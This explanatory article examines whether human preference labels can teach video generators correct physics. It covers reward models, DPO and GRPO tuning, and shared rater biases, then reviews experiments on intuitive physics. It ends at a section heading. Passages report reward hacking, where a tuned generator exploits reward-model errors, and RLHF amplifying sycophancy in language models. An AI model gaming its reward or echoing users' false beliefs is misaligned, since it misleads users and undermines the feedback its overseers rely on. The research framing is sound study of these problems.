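# Can human raters supervise physical plausibility in generated video?

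## How human preferences train a video model, and where rater errors would enter

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces a short clip, usually a few seconds long, from a written prompt. Some generators can also start from a still image or existing footage. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of videos and then tune it. Much of the tuning relies on people who watch pairs of generated clips and record which is better. Developers then adjust the model to produce more clips like the preferred ones.

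Generated motion is often physically wrong: objects float, pass through one another or change shape in mid-air. Human raters asked to correct such faults have watched real things fall and collide all their lives, but psychologists who study intuitive physics (people's untaught expectations about how objects and materials behave) have found that some of those expectations are mistaken. A rater with a mistaken expectation may reward the wrong clip, and if most raters share the mistake, the tuned model may end up producing motion that looks convincing but is physically wrong. Whether this happens is mostly an empirical question, and it depends on several separate steps between what a rater sees and the finished model.

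### From two clips to a tuned model

Most current video generators work by removing noise. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how sampling starts from random noise in a compressed representation of video. Guided by the prompt, a neural network removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, and a decoder turns the result into frames. To train the network, developers mix real clips with noise in known proportions and have it predict how to recover the original clips. Nothing in this procedure checks gravity or momentum. The network improves by matching its data, and Li and colleagues point out that web video rarely captures fine physical constraints.

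Post-training means tuning a generator after its main training, using preferences, rewards or selected examples. To collect preferences, the developer runs the generator twice on one prompt, with different starting noise so that the clips differ, and a person compares them. A preference label records which clip the person judged better, overall or on a named quality. A rating is a score that a person gives to a single clip, for example from 1 to 5. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected both from the same annotators and found that models trained on the comparisons predicted human judgments better than models trained on the scores, at every dataset size they tried. Annotators can often judge one clip better than another even when they would give both the same score.

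To turn labels into something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks clip A over clip B, and s(A) and s(B) are scores for how good each clip is. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

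Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a network called a reward model to estimate them. The model takes a clip and its prompt as input and outputs a number. Training adjusts it until the differences between its scores reproduce the human raters' recorded choices as well as possible. It can then score millions of clips that no person has watched.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to tune the generator. In one common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator produces several clips for the same prompt, and the algorithm makes the clips that score above the group's average more probable and the others less. Most versions add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal end point has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues write out for video:

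p_tuned(x) = p_original(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

After tuning, the probability of a clip x is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the clip's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The smaller β is, the more the reward changes the probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It scores a clip as β times the logarithm of the clip's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the generator until the formula fits the labels. The exact probability of a whole clip is impractical to compute for a noise-removing model, so video versions instead use how accurately the two models predict the way back from noise. The two methods can also be combined. Liu and colleagues,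 for example, had their reward model relabel the pairs that they then used for DPO. Rater errors enter both methods through the labels, which training treats as evidence of a difference in quality.

### Three senses of "physically right"

Suppose a camera films a ball that rolls off a table one metre high and falls to the floor in 0.45 seconds. A video model receives the first frame and generates the rest of the scene. In its clip, the ball takes 0.64 seconds to fall, as it would under half of Earth's gravity, and viewers notice nothing odd. The clip is physically plausible, meaning that it looks to viewers like something that could happen. It is not physically correct, because that would require the motion to obey the relevant physical law, whatever viewers think.

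A second generated ball falls in 0.45 seconds and bounces to the right because of a spin that the first frame did not show. This clip is correct and plausible, but it fails on fidelity because it does not match the reference recording, the real footage of the same set-up. A clip can also be correct without seeming plausible. *PHYPROBE* (2026) presents an automatic judge (a model that scores clips in place of a person) trained to approximate perceived plausibility, and reports that unusual but valid motion in real footage can receive a raised violation score.

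Benchmarks differ in which of these they test. *SPAR* (2026) distinguishes whether a video matches the observed course of events, whether it is consistent with physical principles, and whether it shows the event the prompt requested. Annotators for *PhysicsLENS* (2026) gave two scores on four-point scales, one for the visible physics and one for whether the outcome showed a hidden property stated in advance, because the two can disagree. For example, if the prompt describes a closed box as full of bricks and the video shows a person lifting it with a finger, the contact and movement may look faultless even though the box should be too heavy to lift that way.

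A preference label records a viewer's judgment, so it most directly measures plausibility. It provides information about correctness only to the extent that viewers' sense of motion matches physical law, and about fidelity only if the rater can compare the video with the reference recording.

### The argument under test

The worry about human labels breaks down into five premises, each open to a different kind of evidence.

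1. **Raters miss some violations.** Relevant evidence comes from experiments that show people correct and incorrect motion and ask which looks natural, and from studies in which people mark faults in generated clips. Experiments on prediction bear on it less directly, since someone who draws the wrong path for a falling object may still recognise a wrong path on a screen.
2. **The misses are systematic.** The same kinds of violation must escape most raters. Laboratory findings of a common error in a common direction support this, as would a comparison of many raters' verdicts with physical measurements of the same clips. High agreement among raters does not count against it, because a shared blind spot also produces agreement.
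3. **Appearance sways the label.** Statistical tests of what ratings track can show this, ideally with pairs that differ in looks and not in physics, or the reverse.
4. **The reward model learns the resulting tilt.** The test is to compare reward scores with physical errors that someone has measured without asking raters.
5. **Tuning amplifies it.** This calls for physical measurements of a generator's output before and after tuning, preferably beside a second run whose labels lack the bias.

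The first premise does little harm alone. If nobody notices a violation and the two clips are otherwise equal, the label is a tie or random, and the model learns nothing about physics from that pair. Under the third premise, something other than physics decides the label and may favor the clip with the violation, which would teach the model incorrect physics. Raters can also cause errors more directly, by holding a false expectation about how things move and preferring the clip that matches it. The correct clip then loses because its motion looks wrong to them, even if the two clips are equally appealing visually.

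Even careful raters will probably miss some violations. *WorldPhy* (2026) observes that in generated clips of robots handling objects, violations can be brief and fill only a small region of the frame. Its four annotators, all with experience in robotics, gave yes-or-no verdicts on six physical dimensions. An AI model then tried to explain each violation they had marked, and the annotators looked again at those it could not explain. This check catches false alarms, but not violations that the annotators missed the first time.

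The fourth premise can fail even if the raters make no mistakes. Liu and colleagues feed their reward model two frames per second, and a fall from one metre takes less time than the gap between frames. Even if the labels about the speed of that fall were perfect, the model's input would contain little information about it, and the model might learn to score other differences between the winning and losing videos. This is an inference from the sampling rate, not a measured result, but it means that a reward model's failure to detect physical errors is poor evidence that its raters missed them.

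Reward hacking similarly complicates the fifth. Liu and colleagues warn that the tuned generator's clips can keep earning high scores from the reward model while people judge that their quality has dropped. In that case the tuning exploits errors in the reward model that no rater made, so physics can get worse after preference tuning even when the labels are sound.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

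Labels are noisy, and noise as such is no great threat. Let p be the share of raters who would choose clip A if everyone were attentive, and let each rater slip and record the opposite choice with probability ε, regardless of what the clips contain. The observed share p′ then satisfies

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

As long as the slip rate ε is below one half, the clip that most raters prefer still gets most of the votes. Its lead shrinks, though. If the true share p is 80% and raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time, the observed share is 68%. More labels make up for the lost precision. If 101 raters judge a pair independently, each with a 0.7 probability of being correct, the majority is wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000.

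That calculation depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose instead that 70% of people misjudge a certain collision because they share an expectation about it. A majority vote of 101 raters will then be wrong almost every time, and a vote of 10,000 is even more likely to be wrong. The usual quality controls do not help either. Liu and colleagues have three annotators judge each sample and a further reviewer settle disagreements, so an error that all three share never reaches the reviewer.

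In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) provide data on both kinds of error in video. They collected labels on one-second segments of paired clips and used them to train a generator by DPO. An automatic visual-quality score rose from 0.192 for the untuned model to 0.376. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the score was 0.368. With 40% flipped, it was 0.250, a large loss but still better than no tuning. This roughly matches the formula, since flipping 40% of the labels leaves a fifth of the original lead.

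Raters in the same work shared a bias toward clips with little motion. Current generators produce more artifacts when much is moving, so annotators comparing a slow clip with a fast one often chose the cleaner, nearly still one. After Wu and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 pairs in which annotators had preferred one clip, an automatic measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on one set of prompts and from 84.2 to 80.3 on another, even as scores for visual quality and consistency rose. They then made both clips in each pair from partly noised copies of the same real video, so that the two had the same motion and raters could not favor the slower one. With people still labeling the pairs, the measure fell only to 80.0 on the first set and did not fall on the second.

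This is good evidence that premises three to five can all hold at once in a video model, and the repaired pairs make it unlikely that the tuning algorithm alone was responsible. But the amount of motion fell, which doesn't show that the motion became less physically correct. The raters also weren't simply mistaken, since the artifacts they disliked were real.

Research on text feedback also supports the second premise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback for language models and found that inconsistent judgments leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that conditions during labeling shift many judgments together, and that the distortion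 then persists through the reward model. Given these papers, it is reasonable to assume by default that errors in human labels are structured, but neither paper concerns moving objects, so they leave open which errors people share about physics.

### A worked example

In this invented example, clip A is physically sound and has a score of 0. Clip B is sharper, which raises its score by 0.5 for every rater, but it contains a physical error that lowers its score by 2 if the rater notices it. For a rater who misses the error, B's score is 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 that this rater prefers B. For a rater who notices it, B's score is −1.5, and the probability is σ(−1.5) = 0.18.

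If a share q of raters notice the error, the pooled probability that a label favors B is 0.62(1 − q) + 0.18q, which equals one half when q is about 0.28. So B wins the majority whenever fewer than about 28% of raters notice the error, even though those who do consider it four times as important as the sharpness.

The threshold depends heavily on how much B's sharpness is worth. For A to win, about 6% of raters must notice the flaw if sharpness is worth 0.1 points, and half must notice it if sharpness is worth 1 point. The threshold also depends on how random raters' choices are. If each rater always picked the clip with the higher score, the original example would need 50% instead of 28%, because a strong objection would count no more than a mild preference.

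Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. Whether a rater noticed the error is one example. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of beating the others. With two clips, the model favors the one that wins more labels. Averaging the raters' scores would give a slightly different answer. B's average score is 0.5 − 2q, where q is the share of raters who notice the error, so it turns negative once 25% notice. Between 25% and 28%, the fitted model therefore favors B even though raters score it lower on average.

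The example extends to tuning if we assume that A and B are the only clips the generator can make, that it made them equally often at first, and that β is 0.1.

| Raters who notice the error | Labels favoring B | Learned lead of B over A | Share of B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | +0.50 | 99% |
| 10% | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 20% | 53% | +0.14 | 80% |
| 40% | 45% | −0.22 | 10% |

When a narrow majority of raters prefers one kind of clip, tuning makes the model produce that kind almost every time. But the same tuning nearly eliminates the physically wrong clip once 40% of raters notice the error.

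Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version for language models, where the flaw is agreeing with a user's false belief. In their analysis tuning makes a flaw more common exactly when, among the outputs of the untuned model, the flaw goes together with the exponential weight exp(r/β). For a flaw that is either present or absent, the change is

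p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is now the flaw's original frequency, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of flawed and sound outputs. The factor p(1 − p) is easy to overlook. If every clip a generator makes of a splash is wrong in the same way, p is 1, the product is zero, and preferences can make the fault neither better nor worse, because no pair contains a sound splash to prefer.

They also trace the tilt back to the labels, using only comparisons between a flawed and a sound output. The tilt depends on the average log-odds that the flawed output is preferred, so a few comparisons where it is very unlikely to win can outweigh many where it is slightly favored. In video, the learned reward could therefore penalize violations on average, because everyone sees the grotesque ones, and still favor the subtle ones.

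In their experiments, the reward tended to favor agreement on 30 to 40% of prompts containing a false belief. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. One explanation they offer is that a rater who shares the user's misconception may favor the answer that repeats it, which is close to the worry about intuitive physics. The proofs assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and they apply to video only by analogy, though the algebra of the tilt is the same.

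### If bad physics also looks bad

The example assumed that the physically wrong clip looks better. That may be unfair, because whatever makes a generator get a collision wrong may also smear edges, tear textures or make a hand flicker, and a rater who knows nothing about momentum will mark the clip down for those flaws. If B's +0.5 for appearance becomes −0.5, raters who miss the physical error choose B with probability 0.38 and those who see it choose B with probability 0.08, so B is less likely to be chosen however many raters notice the error. Ordinary preferences would then penalize wrong physics without anyone having to judge physics.

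There is some evidence that general human preferences partly reflect physical plausibility. *PHYPROBE* describes a judge trained to score physical violations, without general preference labels. On one human preference benchmark, it agreed with people on 72.7% of pairs, including ties, compared with 68.2% for a reward model built to predict preferences. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, excluding ties, it agreed on 65.3%, compared with 73.6% for their own model. The paper's explanation is that physical violations often come with a broader loss of quality. Many faults are also easy to see. *Physion-Eval* (2026) reports glitches that people could identify in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips.

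The agreement may come from the judge's training data, which includes human plausibility ratings. *PHYPROBE* itself warns that annotators may respond to overall quality when asked about physics. A judge trained on such ratings would agree with general preferences even if physical violations had little to do with visual quality.

*LikePhys* (2025) reports almost no correlation (−0.05) between aesthetic quality and a physics-error measure computed from the likelihoods that generators assign to clips. This weakens the objection with respect to aesthetic quality, although smooth, flicker-free motion was a partial sign of good physics. The correlation also compares whole generators, whereas a rater's label compares two clips. Even if a generator has an attractive style and poor physics overall, its worst-looking clips could still be the ones where its physics fails.

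The link may also not last. Preference tuning removes the defects that raters see, so the remaining physical violations would increasingly occur in otherwise clean clips, where visual quality no longer signals the error. Testing this conjecture would require measurements over successive rounds of tuning. A more direct test of the objection would vary a clip's physics while holding its visual quality, scene, prompt and generator fixed. *PHYPROBE* reports finding no benchmark with reliable human annotations that does this.

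## Experiments on how people predict motion, collisions and liquids

Most evidence of false beliefs in intuitive physics comes from prediction tasks. An experimenter draws or shows a scene without its outcome and asks people what will happen next. Because physics determines the right answer, the experimenter can count the wrong ones and check whether people err in the same direction, which they often do.

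### Curved tubes, dropped balls and cut pendulums

Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw what each ball would do once nothing forced it to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line, because an object changes direction only while a force acts on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported in 1980 that 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, and 51% drew one for a ball leaving a spiral tube. Another problem showed a ball whirled on a string, and 30% thought it would keep curving after release. Thirty-two of the 47 students had completed at least one physics course.

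Some students explained in interviews that the tube gives the ball a curving momentum, which then wears off. This resembles the medieval theory of impetus, that a moving body carries an internal force that gradually fades. In experiments by Hecht and Bertamini (2000), up to half of participants held a related belief, that a ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the thrower's hand. Physics educators disagree about how widespread impetus thinking is. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues argue in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* that the literature may overstate it.

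Many people also expect an object released by a moving carrier to drop straight down, although it keeps the carrier's forward speed as it falls. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second lets go of a ball at a height of one metre, it lands about 60 centimetres ahead of the release point. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews three tests of this belief by McCloskey and colleagues. In a drawing task, about half the participants drew a vertical fall. When participants had to drop a ball onto a floor target while walking, about half let go directly above the target and missed. When they watched videos and animations of a moving carrier releasing an object, about half reported that it fell vertically. The researchers attributed this misperception to the carrier's motion, because the object falls roughly straight down relative to the carrier.

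Caramazza, McCloskey and Green also asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's ball after someone cuts the cord. At the end of a swing the ball is momentarily still, so it falls straight down. At the bottom of the swing it is moving sideways, so it falls in a parabola. About a third of participants wrongly expected a parabola from the end of the swing.

### Water in a tilted glass

In the water-level task, a person sees a tilted glass and indicates where the water's surface would be. The surface of still water stays horizontal when the glass tilts, but some people indicate a surface that tilts with the glass. In research that Vicovaro cites, waitresses made more errors than other groups despite their practice with carrying liquids, perhaps because their work trains them to watch the liquid's position relative to the rim.

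It is harder to say when the water will start to pour. Take a glass of width w that is at least half full, with the water a distance d below the rim. As the glass tilts, the surface pivots about its midpoint, and the water reaches the lip at an angle θ given by

tan θ = 2d/w

If the liquid in an upright glass is 4 centimetres below the rim, a glass 8 centimetres wide starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees, while a glass 4 centimetres wide starts to pour only at 63 degrees. Few people would calculate these angles, but they may not need to. Vicovaro describes a study in which participants predicted the liquid's surface more accurately when they imagined tilting the glass themselves than when they reasoned abstractly.

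### Rules of thumb or a noisy simulation

Psychologists have explained such errors in two main ways, and collisions show the difference well. In tasks David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt studied in the 1980s, viewers watch two spheres collide and bounce apart, and judge how heavy the spheres are. *Intuitive Physics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how researchers compared those judgments with features of the motion, such as the angle at which the spheres separate or the ratio of their speeds before and after the collision.

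The speeds contain the answer. Suppose ball A, moving at speed u, strikes a resting ball B head-on, and they leave at speeds v_A and v_B. Total momentum stays the same, so

m_A / m_B = v_B / (u − v_A)

On the older account, viewers use heuristics instead of working this out. These are simple rules that rely on one feature of the motion, and the feature varies from one collision to another. For example, a viewer might assume that the ball that leaves faster is lighter.

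According to the newer account, called "noisy Newton", people apply roughly the right physical laws to imprecise observations, which they combine with prior beliefs about what is likely. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020) summarize this account in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, and report that models of this kind have explained biases in how people judge relative mass from simulated collisions. If so, people can be consistently biased even though they apply roughly the right laws.

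Let A and B have equal mass, and let A arrive at 1 metre per second. The balls are not very bouncy. Their coefficient of restitution e, the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they approached, is 0.5. Newton's laws give

v_A = u(m_A − e·m_B)/(m_A + m_B)

v_B = u(1 + e)m_A/(m_A + m_B)

so A continues at 0.25 metres per second and B leaves at 0.75. Now take a viewer who expects bouncier balls, with e at 0.9. From equal masses this viewer would expect speeds of 0.05 and 0.95. A is faster than that, which suggests a heavy A that ploughed on through the collision. B is slower than that, which suggests a light A.

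If the viewer saw both speeds with the same precision, these clues would cancel and the balls would correctly seem equal. But errors in judging speed grow roughly in proportion to speed, so the typical error for B is three times that for A. Weighting each clue by the inverse of its squared error gives A's speed nine times the weight of B's. The best-fitting answer is then that A is 1.4 times as heavy as B. (The example holds e at 0.9 and treats u as known exactly. A full model would leave both uncertain, which would change the size of the error.)

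Viewers who share the expectation about bounciness will make the same mistake. Viewers who assume that the faster ball is lighter will also wrongly judge A to be heavier, because B leaves faster. The two accounts differ on whether better viewing conditions would correct the mistake. If viewers could see the speeds precisely enough, those who reason as noisy Newton describes would discover that the balls are equally heavy and not very bouncy, while those who follow the rule of thumb would still call A heavier.

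Neupärtl and colleagues' own experiment supports the newer account. Twenty students slid virtual pucks toward a target by holding down a button. To hit the target, they had to hold it for a time proportional to the puck's mass and to the square root of the distance. The students then watched 24 collisions between a puck of unknown mass and two pucks they had practised with. Afterwards they adjusted their presses to the unknown puck's relative mass, although they had never seen it slide.

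### Predicting where water will flow

Liquids are a harder test for theories of mental simulation because so many parts move at once. Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, showed 65 people images of liquid suspended above a random arrangement of solid obstacles and asked what share of it would end up in each of two basins below. One group judged water and the other honey. Each person first practised on 15 scenes with video feedback, then judged 120 from still images.

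Their model of human prediction represents the liquid as about 50 particles. At each small time step, it computes the density around every particle from its neighbors, with nearer ones counting more. Density determines pressure, and pressure and friction between particles determine how each particle accelerates and moves. The researchers also added damping, which slows each particle in proportion to its speed, and averaged the outcome over a range of damping values to represent uncertainty. For comparison, they ran a more accurate simulation with more particles and no damping.

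In a second experiment, 21 people judged how much of the water or honey would land in a narrow cup. Bates and colleagues chose scenes in which the two liquids end up in different places. The table gives the correlations between average human judgments and each simulation, and between the judgments of two halves of the participants. For honey, it uses the better of two versions of the coarse model.

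| Task | Coarse, damped model | More accurate simulation | Two halves of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basins, water | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Basins, honey | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cup, water | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Cup, honey | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

In every row, people agree with one another more than they agree with the accurate simulation, so their departures from physics are largely shared. The damping suggests that people predict as though water fell more slowly and splashed less than it does. In the basin task, their judgments about water correlated better with the accurate simulation of honey (0.83) than with that of water. In the cup task, however, the correlation between water judgments and simulated honey was about zero, so people weren't simply confusing the two liquids.

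Some of the coarse model's lead in the basin task comes from fitting, since the researchers chose its damping to match people's judgments but did not tune the accurate simulation in the same way. The cup task is a fairer comparison because they reused the fitted values from the first experiment, and the coarse model still led. It is less certain that people simulate particles. A model that treats water as a handful of marbles reached 0.88 in the basin task, and a purely geometric rule that liquid moves down unless something blocks it reached 0.79 for honey in the cup task. Each of these alternatives did badly on some other combination of task and liquid, which is the main argument for the particle model.

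### Tasks that reduce the errors

People may have a roughly Newtonian simulator in their heads that abstract diagrams fail to engage, which could explain the errors in the curved-tube drawings. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, put a real spiral tube on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball leaving it, and also the path of water, as if from a hose. Although the physics is the same, 53 students were right about the water and only 31 about the ball.

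Solving the water problem did not clearly help students solve the ball problem. Among the students who solved the water problem, 58% of those who took it first also solved the ball problem, compared with 37% of those who took the ball problem first. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 53 students in the comparison, a modest benefit remains possible. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that people first look for a memory of a similar event and use their general ideas about physics, which are often wrong, only if they find none. In a follow-up experiment, one student with two years of high-school physics said that water goes straight no matter how twisted the hose is, but that a ball would follow the tube around.

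In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul had the same people apply the same physics in different tasks. The 32 students left after exclusions watched a pendulum swing on a screen. In one task they moved a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was cut, and in another they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the ball's fall, so they could not follow it. Last, they drew the ball's paths on paper, as in the original pendulum study.

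The drawings showed the familiar errors, which varied from person to person. But how people caught and released the ball fitted a model that combined the correct equations of motion with some uncertainty about distance and some noise in the imagined path. Smith and colleagues then tested whether the drawings were poor only because paper pendulums do not move. Watching the motion first changed what people drew, but only because they learned how fast the ball was going. They did not seem to use better principles. Smith and colleagues concluded that people have more than one system of physical knowledge and that the task determines which they use.

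### Errors that survive realistic displays

People still make some errors in realistic settings. In the experiment where people dropped a ball while walking through a real room, half released it too late and missed. Vicovaro lists other examples. People expect heavy objects to fall much faster than light ones, even after handling the actual objects. Heavier objects do tend to fall slightly faster in air, so this belief partly exaggerates a real effect. When a realistic animation of two spheres rolling down ramps and steps stops after two seconds, people do worse than chance at predicting which will reach the ground first. Some mistakes about where a reflection will appear in a mirror are larger in a real room than on paper.

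Vicovaro explains many of these errors as the result of people applying their experience too widely. A steel ball presses harder on the hand than a polystyrene one, so people who use that force to judge speed will expect the steel ball to fall much faster. Like noisy Newton, this explanation assumes that people learn physics from handling things, but it predicts stable errors wherever the feel of an object is misleading.

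*Tangled Physics* (Croom and Firestone, 2024) reports perhaps the clearest case of people misjudging physics, using knots. In the experiment, 49 people saw photographs of pairs of simple knots, each joining two cords, and judged which would be harder to pull apart. The four knots ranged from the strong reef knot down to the grief knot, which can come undone on its own. Participants chose the stronger knot on 42.1% of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. They picked the grief knot in 67% of the pairs that included it and the reef knot in only 34% of its pairs, and nobody ranked the four knots correctly.

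Better displays did not help. A new group of 84 people, who could rotate each knot in a video, scored 49.6%. Another group, who saw a diagram of how the strands crossed beneath each photograph, scored 36.9%. But when Croom and Firestone asked people only to match each photograph to one of four diagrams, they were right 92.5% of the time. They could see how the cords ran, but either didn't know what followed from it or got it wrong. An ordinary shoelace bow contains a reef knot, and people predict gears and pulleys well despite handling them less often, so unfamiliarity seems a poor explanation for the errors, even though few people know these knots by name.

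### From predicting an outcome to rating a clip

People who predict motion wrongly may still label video correctly, because a rater only has to recognise a wrong path, not produce the right one. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories in the presence and absence of motion* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) reports that adults are better at choosing between natural and unnatural paths in the curved-tube event when they see it in motion.

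Even if people preferred videos that match the paths they draw, the error rates in the classic experiments would seldom lead most raters to choose the wrong clip. Suppose raters compare two equally attractive clips of a ball leaving a tube, one with a straight path and one with a curved path. Those who expect a curve mark the straight clip down by 2 points, and everyone else marks the curved clip down by 2, the same penalty as in the earlier worked example. If 51% expect a curve, as for the spiral tube, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the curved clip 51% of the labels. If 33% do, as for the C-shaped tube, the curved clip gets 37%.

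Some of the findings are more worrying than the tube result. Viewers who reported a vertical fall after watching a carrier release an object were misdescribing motion they had just seen, which is close to the mistake a rater would make. With knots, most people were wrong in the same direction because they didn't know what ought to happen, and watching a clip may not correct that. Raters might well accept a generated clip of a climber hanging from a grief knot. If raters judge liquids against a mental simulation in which water is sluggish, an overly calm splash could look right to them and a correct one too violent. Bates and colleagues did not test this, since their participants saw moving liquid only during practice.

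It also matters who does the rating. Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, had 100 people watch videos of unstable block towers and predict on which side most of the blocks would land. The average score was 79%, but individuals ranged from near chance to near perfect. A person's score on half of the towers correlated at 0.50 with their score on the rest, so the differences were not just luck. Spatial skill explained only a little of the variation (a correlation of 0.31), and working memory explained none. Physics training is also an unreliable way to screen raters. In Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander's first experiment, students who had taken physics did only marginally better on the ball problem and not significantly better on the water problem.

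A developer could select better raters with a test like the tower test, which would probably reduce random mistakes but do less to reduce mistakes that most people make. Mitko and Fischer kept only towers for which most pilot participants had agreed with the physics simulation, because they did not want to count reasonable judgments under uncertainty as errors. That choice suits a study of individual skill, but it excludes the scenes that most people get wrong, and a rater with a perfect score might get those wrong too.

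## Experiments on whether people notice wrong motion when they see it

The laboratory task closest to a rater's is the naturalness judgment, in which a viewer decides whether a displayed motion looks natural. Psychologists use these judgments to study the assumptions about the physical world built into human vision, while computer-graphics researchers use them to find out how inaccurate the physics in a game or simulator can be before it bothers viewers.

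Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* that animation can evoke accurate intuitions about motion, at least under some conditions. But people who reject gross errors may still accept moderate ones, so the usefulness of their labels depends partly on how large an error has to be before they object.

### How researchers measure tolerance

An experimenter picks one physical quantity, such as a ball's speed after a collision, and changes it by known amounts while keeping everything else the same. After each clip, the viewer answers "natural" or "distorted". The viewer's threshold is usually the size of change at which they give each answer half the time.

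*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) used an efficient procedure called a staircase. One staircase starts from the correct motion and increases the distortion until the viewer objects, then reduces it until the viewer accepts the motion again, and repeats. It stops after eight reversals, and the threshold is the average of the last four. Another staircase starts from a glaring distortion and works down. The computer shuffles trials from several staircases together so that viewers cannot guess what comes next.

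To estimate how often viewers would accept distortions of other sizes, O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that acceptance falls off as a bell curve. Their formula simplifies to

p(x) = 2^(−(x/x₅₀)²)

where x is the size of the distortion, x₅₀ is the threshold and p is the probability of the answer "natural". At half the threshold p is 0.84, and at twice the threshold it is 0.06. The shape is a guess, since the experiments measured only the halfway point. If it is roughly right, though, it connects thresholds to labels. In the earlier worked example, a sharper clip with a physical error won most labels as long as fewer than about 28% of raters noticed the error. On this curve, 28% of viewers notice an error that is about 70% of the threshold.

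Participants in these experiments have some advantages over raters. They know that the motion may be wrong, they usually watch a single object, and nobody asks them about faces or lighting. Raters' one advantage is having a second clip to compare.

### Gravity

In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality Simulating Different Levels of Gravity*, La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020) seated 16 people in front of screens showing a furnished laboratory in life-size 3D. A virtual wooden ball rolled down a gentle ramp and fell off the end. Participants tried to hit it with a hand-held object, then reported whether its motion had looked natural. The researchers set gravity separately for the ramp and the fall.

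| Gravity on the ramp | Gravity in the air | Trials with the answer "natural" (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's | Earth's | 83.3% |
| Half | Half | 66.7% |
| Earth's | Half | 58.3% |
| Earth's | Double | 41.7% |
| Double | Double | 26.8% |

People can tell Earth's gravity from the alternatives, but not reliably. They object much more to doubled gravity than to halved gravity, although both change the duration of a fall from rest by the same factor (about 1.4). This asymmetry matters for video generators because measured falls in generated clips tend to be too slow, which is the error people object to less. Answers also varied more for the half-gravity ball. The middle half of its scores spanned 74 percentage points, compared with 26 for the ball under Earth's gravity.

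Suppose a rater compares an Earth-gravity clip with a half-gravity clip and judges each independently at the rates in the table. In 28% of cases only the half-gravity clip will look unnatural, and in 11% only the Earth-gravity clip will. In the remaining 61%, both or neither will, so the rater has no physical reason to prefer either. If the half-gravity clip is also sharper by 0.5 points, as in the worked example, and looking unnatural again lowers a clip's score by 2 points, the half-gravity clip wins 53% of the labels. A double-gravity clip with the same sharpness advantage wins only 37%. The point values are invented, but the example shows that a modest difference in how often raters notice an error can determine whether the labels penalize it.

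The figures for video raters could well be worse. In La Scaleia and colleagues' experiment, naturalness judgments depended partly on how well participants had timed their attempt to hit the ball, whereas video raters only watch. The researchers also recommend backgrounds with clear cues to size and distance, which a generated clip may lack. But hiding the first part of the fall made no significant difference to the judgments. The researchers take this as evidence that people have an internal model of Earth's gravity and extrapolate the fall from what they saw on the ramp.

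People also seem to underestimate how much falling objects accelerate. In *A visual bias for falling objects*, Phan, Jörges and colleagues (2024) had students watch a basketball cross a simulated room four metres high and wide, and say whether it was speeding up or slowing down. A ball moving down had to accelerate more than a ball moving up before it seemed to move at constant speed. There was no such difference between leftward and rightward motion. Real falls presumably look less accelerated too, and viewers learn from them what is normal, so this bias need not make a wrong fall look right. It may help explain why, in earlier work cited by Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel, people rated falls at constant speed about as natural as falls with Earth's acceleration.

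### Playback speed

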